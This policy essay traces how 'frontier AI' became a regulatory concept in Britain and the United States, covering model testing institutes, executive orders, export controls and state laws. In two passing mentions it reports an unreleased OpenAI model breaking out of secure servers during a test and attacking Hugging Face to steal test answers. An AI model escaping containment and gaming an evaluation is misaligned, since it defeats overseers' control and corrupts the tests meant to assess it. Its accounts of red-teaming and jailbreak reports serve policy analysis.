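GPT-4 was at the front of the field in July 2023, so it was a frontier model by rank, but Anderljung and colleagues judged that no model then in use appeared to have dangerous capabilities of the severity they had in mind. A model could also remain at the frontier by danger after losing its rank. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it would be just as dangerous three years after its release, and probably cheaper to run, even if a dozen models outperformed it by then and nobody would call it cutting-edge.

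Some very dangerous systems meet neither test. When researchers used a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues excluded such narrow tools because they thought more targeted laws would be a better fit.

Under the danger-based definition, a regulator has to estimate how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Its authors admitted this drawback, and some of the 24 preferred to define the frontier by rank for that reason. The danger-based definition also frames the choice of remedy, whether or not anyone intended it to. If a dangerous ability is what makes a model "frontier", testing for dangerous abilities looks like the obvious first step, and questions about who owns the model or who pays for damage look like a different subject.

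At its launch, the Frontier Model Forum defined frontier models by comparing them with other models, describing them as ones that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this covered no existing model, not even GPT-4, because none could exceed the most advanced one. By the Seoul summit of May 2024, the British government had also switched to a relative definition, which covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Schuett, who had helped write the danger-based definition, adopted the British wording in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*.

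It is hard to say whom the change favoured. A definition based on rank disadvantages the industry because a company cannot escape it by arguing that its newest model is harmless. But it also means that the rules concern a handful of leading firms, which officials will get to know well.

### Should officials use the word at all?

People working on AI risk considered how the word "frontier" would sound to officials. In 2023, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* compared terms for non-specialist audiences on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people worried about catastrophic risks. The post advised against "superintelligence", which sounds like science fiction, and favoured "advanced AI" as a neutral default. "Frontier" seemed to be well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, who had Kennedy's "New Frontier" as a precedent, though one person associated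 it with American colonialism.

The post's author also noticed that industry seemed to have converged on "frontier", and warned that using the term might make people seem more sympathetic to industry. This counts against the idea that safety advocates were simply repeating the companies' message, because an advocate saw closeness to the companies as a drawback. Even so, the companies' choice of term had some effect. One expert quoted in the post preferred "highly capable foundation model" but sometimes said "frontier model", "especially since the announcement of the Frontier Model Forum".

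Gina Helfrich argues in *The harms of terminology* (2024) that everyone should reject the term "frontier AI". In her account, people concerned with existential risk promoted it and the British government spread it. She thinks it adds to the hype around AI, rebrands models that already do serious social and environmental harm, and shifts attention to harms that are only hypothetical. She also objects to the metaphor's colonial history. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a related objection in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), where they compare AI companies to the gold miners of 1840s California, who trespassed on public land and were still allowed to claim what they found.

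Helfrich's point about attention is the stronger part of her case, since a summit has limited time and Britain spent most of it on frontier risks. Her contrast between real and hypothetical harm has become less convincing since July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's secure servers during a test and attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face to steal the answers, as Wakefield (2026) recounts in *Frontier Panic*.

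The usual reply to Helfrich is that people need some word for the most capable models. Schuett acknowledges her criticism and keeps using the term. The EU's experience partly supports the reply. Its AI Act defines "general-purpose AI" models as those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how dangerous they are or how they rank against other models. Legislators still wanted a narrower group for the strictest duties, the models with "systemic risk". But the word did not have to be "frontier". Microsoft had used a clumsier alternative, "highly capable foundation model", in May 2023.

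Officials had many alternatives to "frontier AI". The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collected 101 definitions of 69 terms and warned that such labels can affect what policymakers put on their agenda and how well laws work. "Foundation model" and "general-purpose AI" describe what a model can be used for, which leaves open whether the main problem is bioweapons, bias or market power. "Frontier AI" is defined by danger, so using the term settles that question in advance.

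Some critics think even the neutral terms pick out the wrong thing. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, point out that one model might write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants. These uses share little besides technical properties such as size and training compute, so rules for the model as a whole end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The paper proposes regulating uses and effects instead. This is persuasive for hiring software, where the harm depends on what the employer does with the result, but less so for help with a bioweapon, where it is too late to regulate once someone uses the model that way. The disagreement is not simply between industry and its critics, since Microsoft employed an author of this paper and an author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

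## The United Kingdom: from sector rules to testing models before release

On 29 March 2023 the British government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal statement of proposed policy) in which testing models played little part. One section was headed "Regulating the use – not the technology". Within eight months the government had hosted a summit on frontier AI and founded a public institute to test models before their release.

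### A plan built on uses

The government reasoned that the same technology carries different risks in different settings, so a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis. Each existing regulator would therefore apply five principles in its own field, including safety, fairness and a way to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force at first, though ministers expected to require regulators to take account of them later. The government ruled out a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and conflict with the existing regulators.

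Foundation models fitted this plan badly. The government admitted that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, because the same model might be used in a search engine, a medical device and a law firm. It still judged specific action "premature". It also left liability law unchanged for the time being, and warned that placing too much responsibility on developers of foundation models would hamper innovation.

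The white paper, the starting point for UK policy, already reflected industry influence. The government wrote it after long consultation with business and reported that industry had praised its approach. Under its plan, developers would have had no new duties specific to their models. Anyone who thinks the later turn to frontier models served developers has to explain what they stood to lose under the original plan, which on paper required even less of them.

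It already contained some of the later ideas. The government suggested monitoring the computation used to train large language models, perhaps with compulsory reporting above a certain size, and consulted the public on this. It planned a central team to watch for "high impact but low probability" dangers, and gave existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example. All this came before the two papers of May and July 2023 that did most to define frontier AI, so officials cannot have taken these ideas from those papers, though they may have heard them from the same circle of researchers.

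### The turn to frontier risk

In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The white paper had already included existential risk two months earlier, so developers did not introduce the idea at this meeting. After the spring, officials put more effort into working on that risk.

The government's changing description of its AI taskforce shows the shift. In the white paper, the taskforce's job was to build British capability in foundation models and secure their benefits. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, published on 18 June, put safety research first and opportunities second. On 7 September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report under its new name, and its mission was now to build a team that could "evaluate risk at the frontier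 of AI". Ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged this role.

Hogarth, an investor who had co-written an annual review of AI, arrived in June and found that the department had only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined experience, some of it gained at AI companies, and Hogarth (2023) reported 150 years by the end of October. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had meanwhile promised the taskforce "deep model access".

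Its outside help came mostly from elsewhere. Most of the first partners were non-profits, among them ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's testing team. The first seven members of the advisory board included the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, two other national security officials, a family doctor, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had once worked at OpenAI. None of the seven worked for a leading AI developer at the time. (Another member, Matt Clifford, took a lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a committee chair's letter objecting to it.)

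This is better evidence of influence from safety researchers and the security services than from companies. The group was also narrow, as the taskforce introduced no board member as an expert in competition, employment or consumer protection. People from those fields might have asked different questions about the same models.

The new emphasis reached an international audience at the Bletchley summit in November. On the second day, several governments and leading developers backed a voluntary plan for governments to test new models before release. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit, and it took over from the taskforce. In *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) describes the institute as the world's first state-sponsored body focused on the safety of advanced AI.

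None of this repealed the March plan. The UK government's February 2024 response to the consultation, also called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, presented the institute alongside the white paper's framework. In September 2026 British rules for AI still consisted of general laws on matters such as data protection, competition and product safety, as Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) explains. That December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, still described oversight as sector-based, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

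The testing of models ran alongside the sector rules. It clearly displaced only one part of the white paper, the judgement that foundation models did not yet need special treatment. The strong version of the crowding-out charge is therefore hard to sustain in Britain, where use-based regulation continued. A weaker version still holds, because the white paper had found that many regulators lacked expertise in AI, yet the government's most visible recruitment drive was for a body that is not a regulator.

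### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

Testing is voluntary, so a developer in California can decide whether to let the institute in London see its new model. No law fixes how early the testers get the model or how long they can keep working on it. If the developer hands it over three days before launch, the testers have only three days for pre-release testing.

The testers then look for particular abilities, especially in hacking and biology, which worried the taskforce most from the start. In a hacking test, they might give the model a simulated company network and record how far it gets towards taking control. In a biology test, they might ask for help with the difficult steps in growing a virus and have specialists mark the answers. They also do "red-teaming", trying to make the model misbehave, for example by finding prompts that get round its refusals. Their findings depend on their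 access to the model. Testers who can switch off the refusals learn what the model can do, while those who use the public version learn what an ordinary user could get out of it.

Developers see the test results, but *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) cites the journalist Billy Perrigo's finding that, for reasons of security and intellectual property, the institute often doesn't tell the public what the results were or whether companies acted on them. There is a good case for some of this secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers. But it also means that outsiders can seldom check whether testing changed anything.

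If the result is bad, the institute can warn the developer and tell ministers, but it cannot stop the release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public and company assessments differ. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers in October 2026 that they should not release a system if they could not control the risks. He had no power to order them to withhold it.

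Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that the institute found two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. This is a serious finding about ability, but once a model passes the hardest test, the test cannot measure how much further the model could go or distinguish it from a stronger successor. The score also does not show how many real networks are as weak as the simulated one, or whether the companies' safeguards would stop a criminal from using the tools this way.

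### What testing a model cannot see

Many harms depend on where people use a model. According to Rough, some researchers think safety depends on the setting as well as on the model's capabilities. Rough gives the example of a diagnostic tool that works less well for patients from minority ethnic groups. A tester could catch part of this in advance by trying the model on varied patient records, but could not find out whether doctors in a busy clinic would notice its mistakes, or whether the hospital would cut the staff who used to check. The white paper's approach was designed for problems of this kind. The taskforce gave them some attention too, and brought in the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to develop "social evaluations".

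Testing before release can also come too late. OpenAI had not yet released the model that attacked Hugging Face. Companies now use their newest models for their own research, so a dangerous model might do damage, or help build a more dangerous one, months before release. The committee counted weak controls on training and internal use among ten gaps in Britain's framework.

Chinese companies are outside the arrangement, and the committee observed that they increasingly publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. Anyone can then download the model, and the committee noted that it becomes hard to control. China has its own tests before launch, but British officials do not run them. An agreement with three or four American companies therefore offers little protection against these models.

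Testing is still necessary despite these gaps. The gaps matter for the charge of cognitive capture because a government that came to equate AI safety with what its institute measures would overlook them. British MPs have not overlooked them, since they listed several in an official report.

### Copies abroad and a new name

Other governments soon copied the UK's approach. The United States set up an institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology and later made its own testing agreements with developers. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed, and in May 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul to link such institutes in a network. Institutes are easy to copy because they need no new law and a government can announce one at a summit. Their rapid spread is therefore weak evidence that officials everywhere had come to share one view of the problem.

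The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute its predecessor had created, and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This moved the institute further from the harms that sector regulators deal with. National security concerns are a more likely reason for the change than developers' influence, although testing for bioweapons and not for biased hiring presumably places no great burden on developers.

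### The promised law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July made a similar commitment. By October 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do this, as Rough records. It had taken powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make rules on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

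The summer's incidents revived the question. Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, that the full range of interventions remained under consideration. In mid-October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). In its November report, the committee called for new laws and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

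On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that humans had to stay in control of AI. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, including that independent experts should check how developers manage risks. Six days later Reynolds told the BBC that such testing before release should not become a legal duty. He feared that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, and said no country could pass such a law on its own. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

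As of 7 December 2026, Britain has no frontier AI bill, and its business secretary opposes the main duty many people would expect in one. The closest it has to a legal power to test models is the clause in the cyber bill, which Parliament has not yet passed.

### Does voluntary testing hold off binding rules?

Yew and Judge offer a theory of why a country might end up with a lot of testing and little law. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that computer code can reduce the burden the law places on a company. Wu distinguished mechanisms of avoidance, which help a company escape an existing rule, from mechanisms of change, which help it obtain a more favourable one. His main example of avoidance was file-sharing software designed to get round copyright law, and he thought of change mainly as lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technical work can also be a mechanism of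 change, and that evaluations are an example.

Yew and Judge argue that developers present evaluations as rigorous enough for the public to trust a company that promises extra safeguards when a test shows a certain ability. They say developers also call the science of evaluation "nascent" and conclude that legislators should not write it into law yet and that governments should help it mature. In their view, when public institutes and university researchers do that work, evaluations look more authoritative and the voluntary promises more adequate. Yew and Judge cite OpenAI and Anthropic, which both described the science as nascent; Anthropic did so while arguing against prescriptive legislation in California. They fear that a public institute's role could shift from making AI safe to persuading people that the companies' own arrangements are enough.

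The two claims about evaluations are compatible, because evaluations can be worth running before anyone knows enough to write a good standard for them. Yew and Judge say that the techniques they discuss may well protect people. Their complaint is that officials who look only at this protective purpose will consider too few remedies.

In Britain, testing did not cause the original delay in legislation, because the government put off legislating on foundation models in March 2023, before it had an institute. There is better evidence that testing now prolongs the delay. Constantin cites a report in the Guardian that officials fear a new regulator could lead the institute to lose its early access to American tools. If so, the voluntary arrangement has become an argument against a compulsory one. This would be closer to ordinary bargaining power than to cognitive capture, because the institute's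 work depends on the companies' consent whether or not anyone in government admires them.

Other events suggest the opposite. The day before Burnham spoke to MPs, the institute wrote to warn him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He quoted the letter when he called for independent checks, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). An institute that existed to reassure the public would hardly have written it. But Burnham also said he had intervened partly because of conversations with the leading developers, some of whom had told him that intervention was needed. The Prime Minister's Office confirms in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that he had spoken that weekend to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Company heads can clearly still influence directly how a British prime minister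 understands the problem, as they could in 2023.

The best defence of the institute is that it lets the government test models itself instead of relying on the companies. Hogarth warned in his first report that without a neutral tester, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". A state with its own testers is less likely to repeat the SEC's mistake with the banks' risk models. They can find dangers that a company missed or played down, and they can tell when a company exaggerates one.

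Expertise reduces this dependence but doesn't end it, because the testers still need the company's permission to begin. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A legal right of access would help, but Byrne and Reynolds disagree about whether Britain could enforce one. Byrne thinks Parliament can set terms for any AI sold in the country, while Reynolds thinks the companies might sell it elsewhere.

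## The US federal government: model testing under Biden and Trump

Labour inherited Britain's testing institute from a government that had broadly the same idea of its purpose, but the American handover was hostile. Donald Trump campaigned on repealing President Biden's executive order on AI and revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In 2026 his administration nevertheless set up its own system for testing models before release, and it went further than Biden's had by making a developer withdraw two models. This suggests that belief in testing frontier models was not confined to Biden's officials.

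### From promises to a reporting duty

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, to guard the models' weights against theft, and to publish what the models could and could not do. The promises covered only models more powerful than any already released, which excluded GPT-4. In their tests the companies would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the use of tools to control other systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and social harms such as bias.

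Three months later Biden turned part of this into a legal duty. Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and how the model did in safety tests. Until official guidance on testing existed, they had to report any tests they had run on bioweapons, hacking, the use of software or tools to influence events, and self-copying. These closely match the first four subjects in the July commitments, in the same order, but leave out the fifth, bias.

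That is fairly good textual evidence that an arrangement negotiated with developers shaped a federal rule. It does not show who drew up the list, because White House staff helped write the commitments and Shevlane and colleagues had published a similar list in May. The order's wording also did not always suit developers, since a model counted as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

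The reporting duty began at 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the Commerce Department could change both figures. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to train a model up to the main threshold. The reporting rules gave the government information but did not let officials stop a release.

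### Workers, civil rights and consumers

The frontier provisions were a small part of a long order with eight guiding principles. One principle warned against AI that worsens jobs or subjects employees to undue surveillance. Another dealt with discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, and a third with fraud and other harms to consumers. The order even called for action on dominant firms' control of chips, computing power and data. This range suggests that the officials who wrote the order could think about more than frontier models.

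The order's provisions differed in force, however. It required frontier developers to file reports, but on jobs and discrimination it mostly told agencies to write guidance and enforce existing laws, and it only encouraged independent regulators to use their powers. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, counts only two main categories of regulation on AI and cloud companies in the order. These were presumably the reporting requirement and a plan to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models, both of which concerned national security.

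The law explains this imbalance at least as well as the possibility that officials may have taken frontier risk more seriously than other harms. A president needs a statute to impose duties on private companies. The Defense Production Act let Biden demand information for national defence. He had no equivalent for hiring software, though employers who used it already had to obey anti-discrimination law.

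### Testing by agreement, and AI Now's charge

The American AI safety institute was part of a standards agency that does not regulate, so it could not require developers to give it access to their models. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on research and testing, including access to new models before their release.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, saw these agreements as a sign that officials had been won over to regulating "in lockstep with and led by industry-centered expertise". It argued in 2025 that concern about existential risk had often drawn attention away from the harms companies were already causing, and had tied governments more closely to the industry. Most safety efforts were voluntary and led by companies, and the British and American institutes had developed testing standards with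 firms such as Anthropic and Scale AI, which supplies data to developers and tests their models.

AI Now's examples show that developers had a regular route to the officials who designed tests. They are weaker evidence that developers persuaded those officials, because the institute, like its British counterpart, needed the companies' consent. AI Now's account also includes evidence against capture. It praises Biden's order for making progress on accountability through the government's own use and purchase of AI, and it quotes Vice President Kamala Harris, who said in London as the Bletchley summit opened that threats "currently causing harm" also needed action.

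AI Now makes a better point about the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later his company was lobbying against a narrow frontier safety bill in California. Developers evidently supported frontier regulation in principle more than they supported this bill.

### Trump keeps the testers

Trump's revocation ended the reporting duty along with the order's provisions on workers, civil rights and consumers, but the institute remained. Three weeks later Scale AI announced a partnership with it. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The voluntary testing continued, now with a focus on national security.

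Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 focused mostly on removing regulation but also called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks. Technology companies welcomed its promise to cut red tape, and some safety advocates gave qualified support to many of its recommendations, according to the website Just Security.

CAISI's survival at this stage is weak evidence that officials had adopted developers' idea of frontier risk, because testing cost little and no company had to take part. Trump's officials' opinion of the people who had promoted frontier risk is more telling. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". An administration whose AI adviser said this was unlikely to absorb Anthropic's outlook without noticing.

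### The June order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from general release. It instead set up a $100 million coalition to strengthen cyber defences. According to Tech Policy Press's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, officials began to plan a response. Some of them publicly likened it to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs. In early May several more developers agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

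The draft order was much milder than drug approval. It let developers choose to share a model for up to 90 days and ruled out licensing, but Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before it was due. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, attributes the cancellation to objections from Silicon Valley, which Sacks, who had left his post, passed on by telephone. Trump said the next day that the order "gets in the way" when America was leading China.

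On 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed nearly the same text, with the longest testing period cut from 90 days to 30. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, called the order a fairly major win for the officials worried about safety and a significant loss for Sacks's side. Industry had still got the shorter testing period through ordinary lobbying, for which there is better evidence than for any influence on how officials think.

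The new arrangement is less like Biden's than PPC Land suggested in *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, which said that it "closely mirrors" Biden's.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above 10²⁶ training operations, until officials set other criteria | Those the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates, using a secret threshold of hacking ability |
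| What developers do | Must report training plans, security measures and test results | May give the government access for up to 30 days |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Workers, civil rights and consumers | A principle on each, carried out mostly through guidance and existing law | No provisions |

The 30-day period in the June order comes before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before its public release. Many accounts instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

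The White House insisted that it was not conducting "AI model oversight", which it called overreach that would chill free speech and innovation, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. But a summary of the executive order by its allies on the House Republican Policy Committee uses the term "frontier AI models" and defines it, following the intelligence agencies, as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance. The definition comes from guidance issued in 2024, when Biden was president.

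### Two models withdrawn, a third delayed

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter using export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, saying it had no other way to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the ban as the first known use of export-control powers of its kind.

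Accounts of the reason for the directive differ. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report on a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, and the White House feared that China could get access to Mythos. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix the flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot check either account.

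The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. That testing did not rule out later intervention, and officials acted on new information after the model's release. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new frontier releases. But it repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

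On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with officials. It had planned an open launch but limited access at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. Anthropic's models had become available again on 1 July.

In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the journal Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Writing earlier for the Center for American Progress, Conner had argued that no single step created a licence, but that after the action against Anthropic every developer knew what might follow a refusal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used a similar phrase and predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

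The description fits GPT-5.6 well, since its developer waited twelve days for permission that the law did not require. It is harder to say whether it fits in general. Under a licensing system, a company can try to meet published conditions and can challenge a refusal in court. Developers in 2026 have been able to do neither, which leaves them more exposed than a formal licensing system would.

### The framework nobody outside may read

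Trump's order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers" and mentioned no other group. Officials met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and on 4 August they joined Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to review the final version. The companies agreed to the framework, but the public could not see it, although nothing in the order made the framework itself classified.

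Most of what is known about its contents comes from people familiar with the talks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Developers submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, they may have to limit their own employees' access, a restriction few companies would choose.

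The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. It is hard to tell whom this helps. Companies that publish their weights escape the review, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that Washington worries about most.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August and sued for it on 1 September. The government released 132 pages that month, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October it refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. The framework takes up seven pages, and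 another 46 are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

The first of those messages is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the framework was finished. Officials were therefore already approving a developer's customers while the rules for doing so were still in draft. The officials say they took the names from confidential customer lists submitted to them, so it seems that companies proposed the partners and the government cleared them.

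Keeping some of this secret is reasonable, because a published hacking threshold could help a developer train a model to score just below it, and customer lists are commercially sensitive. These reasons don't obviously apply to the basic terms of the framework, such as what a developer agrees to and what happens if it declines.

### A habit of mind or a security interest?

Perhaps officials returned to testing because they could no longer imagine another way to oversee AI. The debate over the June order gives this some support. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order contained the scaffolding of a workable system and faulted it for making participation optional. Lori Trahan, a congresswoman who has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency in charge instead of the security services. The James Madison Institute,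 a free-market think tank that feared any regulatory "choke point", endorsed the idea that developers share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. These critics disagree about who should do the testing and whether a company may refuse, but none of them questions that oversight begins with the most capable models. (People commenting on an order about testing will, of course, mostly discuss testing.)

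However, officials did have other ideas. Much of the June order is about defence. It told agencies to secure their own networks, help rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, and set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws. Export controls are another such idea, since they limit who can use a model regardless of test results. Trump's officials also knew about Biden's rules on hiring and workplace surveillance, and discarded them. The election is enough to explain why those alternatives disappeared, without supposing that a focus on frontier risk had made officials overlook them.

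The security agencies' own interests explain more. The order's threshold covers only hacking, and leaves out bioweapons and models escaping human control, which had been central to the frontier papers of 2023. The NSA's job is to break into foreign networks and protect American ones, so it would want early access to a powerful hacking tool, and would want to keep it from China, even without any influence from AI developers. On this reading, Trump's government borrowed the vocabulary of frontier AI for its own purpose. The best evidence for this is the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, which hurt the company whose ideas officials had supposedly absorbed.

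The administration's dispute with Anthropic complicates that evidence. It began in February, when the Defense Department moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress suspects that retaliation played a part, though it accepts that the action may have been legitimate. Retaliation would be just as strong evidence against capture by Anthropic, but weak evidence of what the security agencies thought.

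The change of president was also an imperfect test. The intelligence agencies had a definition of frontier AI before Trump returned, and CAISI already had agreements with developers when Mythos appeared. Extending an existing arrangement was the quickest response. Earlier choices had probably made testing the easiest option, though not the only one officials could imagine, which is a modest version of the first explanation.

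In a third account, Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, J. Benton Heath argues that Trump governs by controlling access to things people need, in alliance with favoured companies, and that the order lets the White House and a few leading developers decide together who gets the best models. Large firms may prefer this to a statute because they can expect to influence officials who have wide discretion. The customer lists and the developers' role in drafting the framework fit this account. The treatment of Anthropic shows the risk in such an alliance. By the end of June, some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

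AI Now's charge therefore fits 2024 better than 2026. Government testers depended on the developers' cooperation and expertise, and still do, but by June 2026 the government was also willing to overrule a developer. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI companies' decisions have to be made in the public interest. His argument still applies, because a secret arrangement between those companies and the security services gives the public no way to tell whether they are.

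The text of the framework would show how much of the developers' advice the government took, especially if read alongside the comments that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made on the draft. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for secrecy.

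## US states: company capability thresholds written into law

The federal government's testing framework is secret, but California, New York and Illinois have put their rules for frontier developers into public statutes. All three states require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. These frameworks began as voluntary company policies, and the laws still leave the most important choices in them to the companies.

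### How a capability threshold works

Capability thresholds turn a safety policy into a set of if-then promises, so people can agree on the policy even if they disagree about what AI will be able to do. Someone who doubts that a model will ever help a novice build a weapon gives up little by promising to add safeguards if one does.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy, for example, included a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. If a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to protect its weights better against theft and make it much harder to misuse for weapons. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 that month, the company ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon. Those with the model's help scored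 about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that this was "significant" help, and released the model with the stronger safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers.

Anthropic chose the ability, wrote the threshold, designed the trial and judged the result. It was cautious in this case, but a less careful developer could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same numbers without clearly breaking its policy.

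### From company policy to international pledge

Anthropic published the first of these policies on 19 September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy. A week later the evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, published its own explanation of the idea. Anthropic credited the non-profit with originating it, so developers did not simply invent capability thresholds to suit themselves. But the two groups had worked closely together, and both hoped to influence regulation. Paul Christiano, who ran ARC Evals' parent organisation, wrote that autumn that he supported such policies partly because he thought they made effective regulation more likely.

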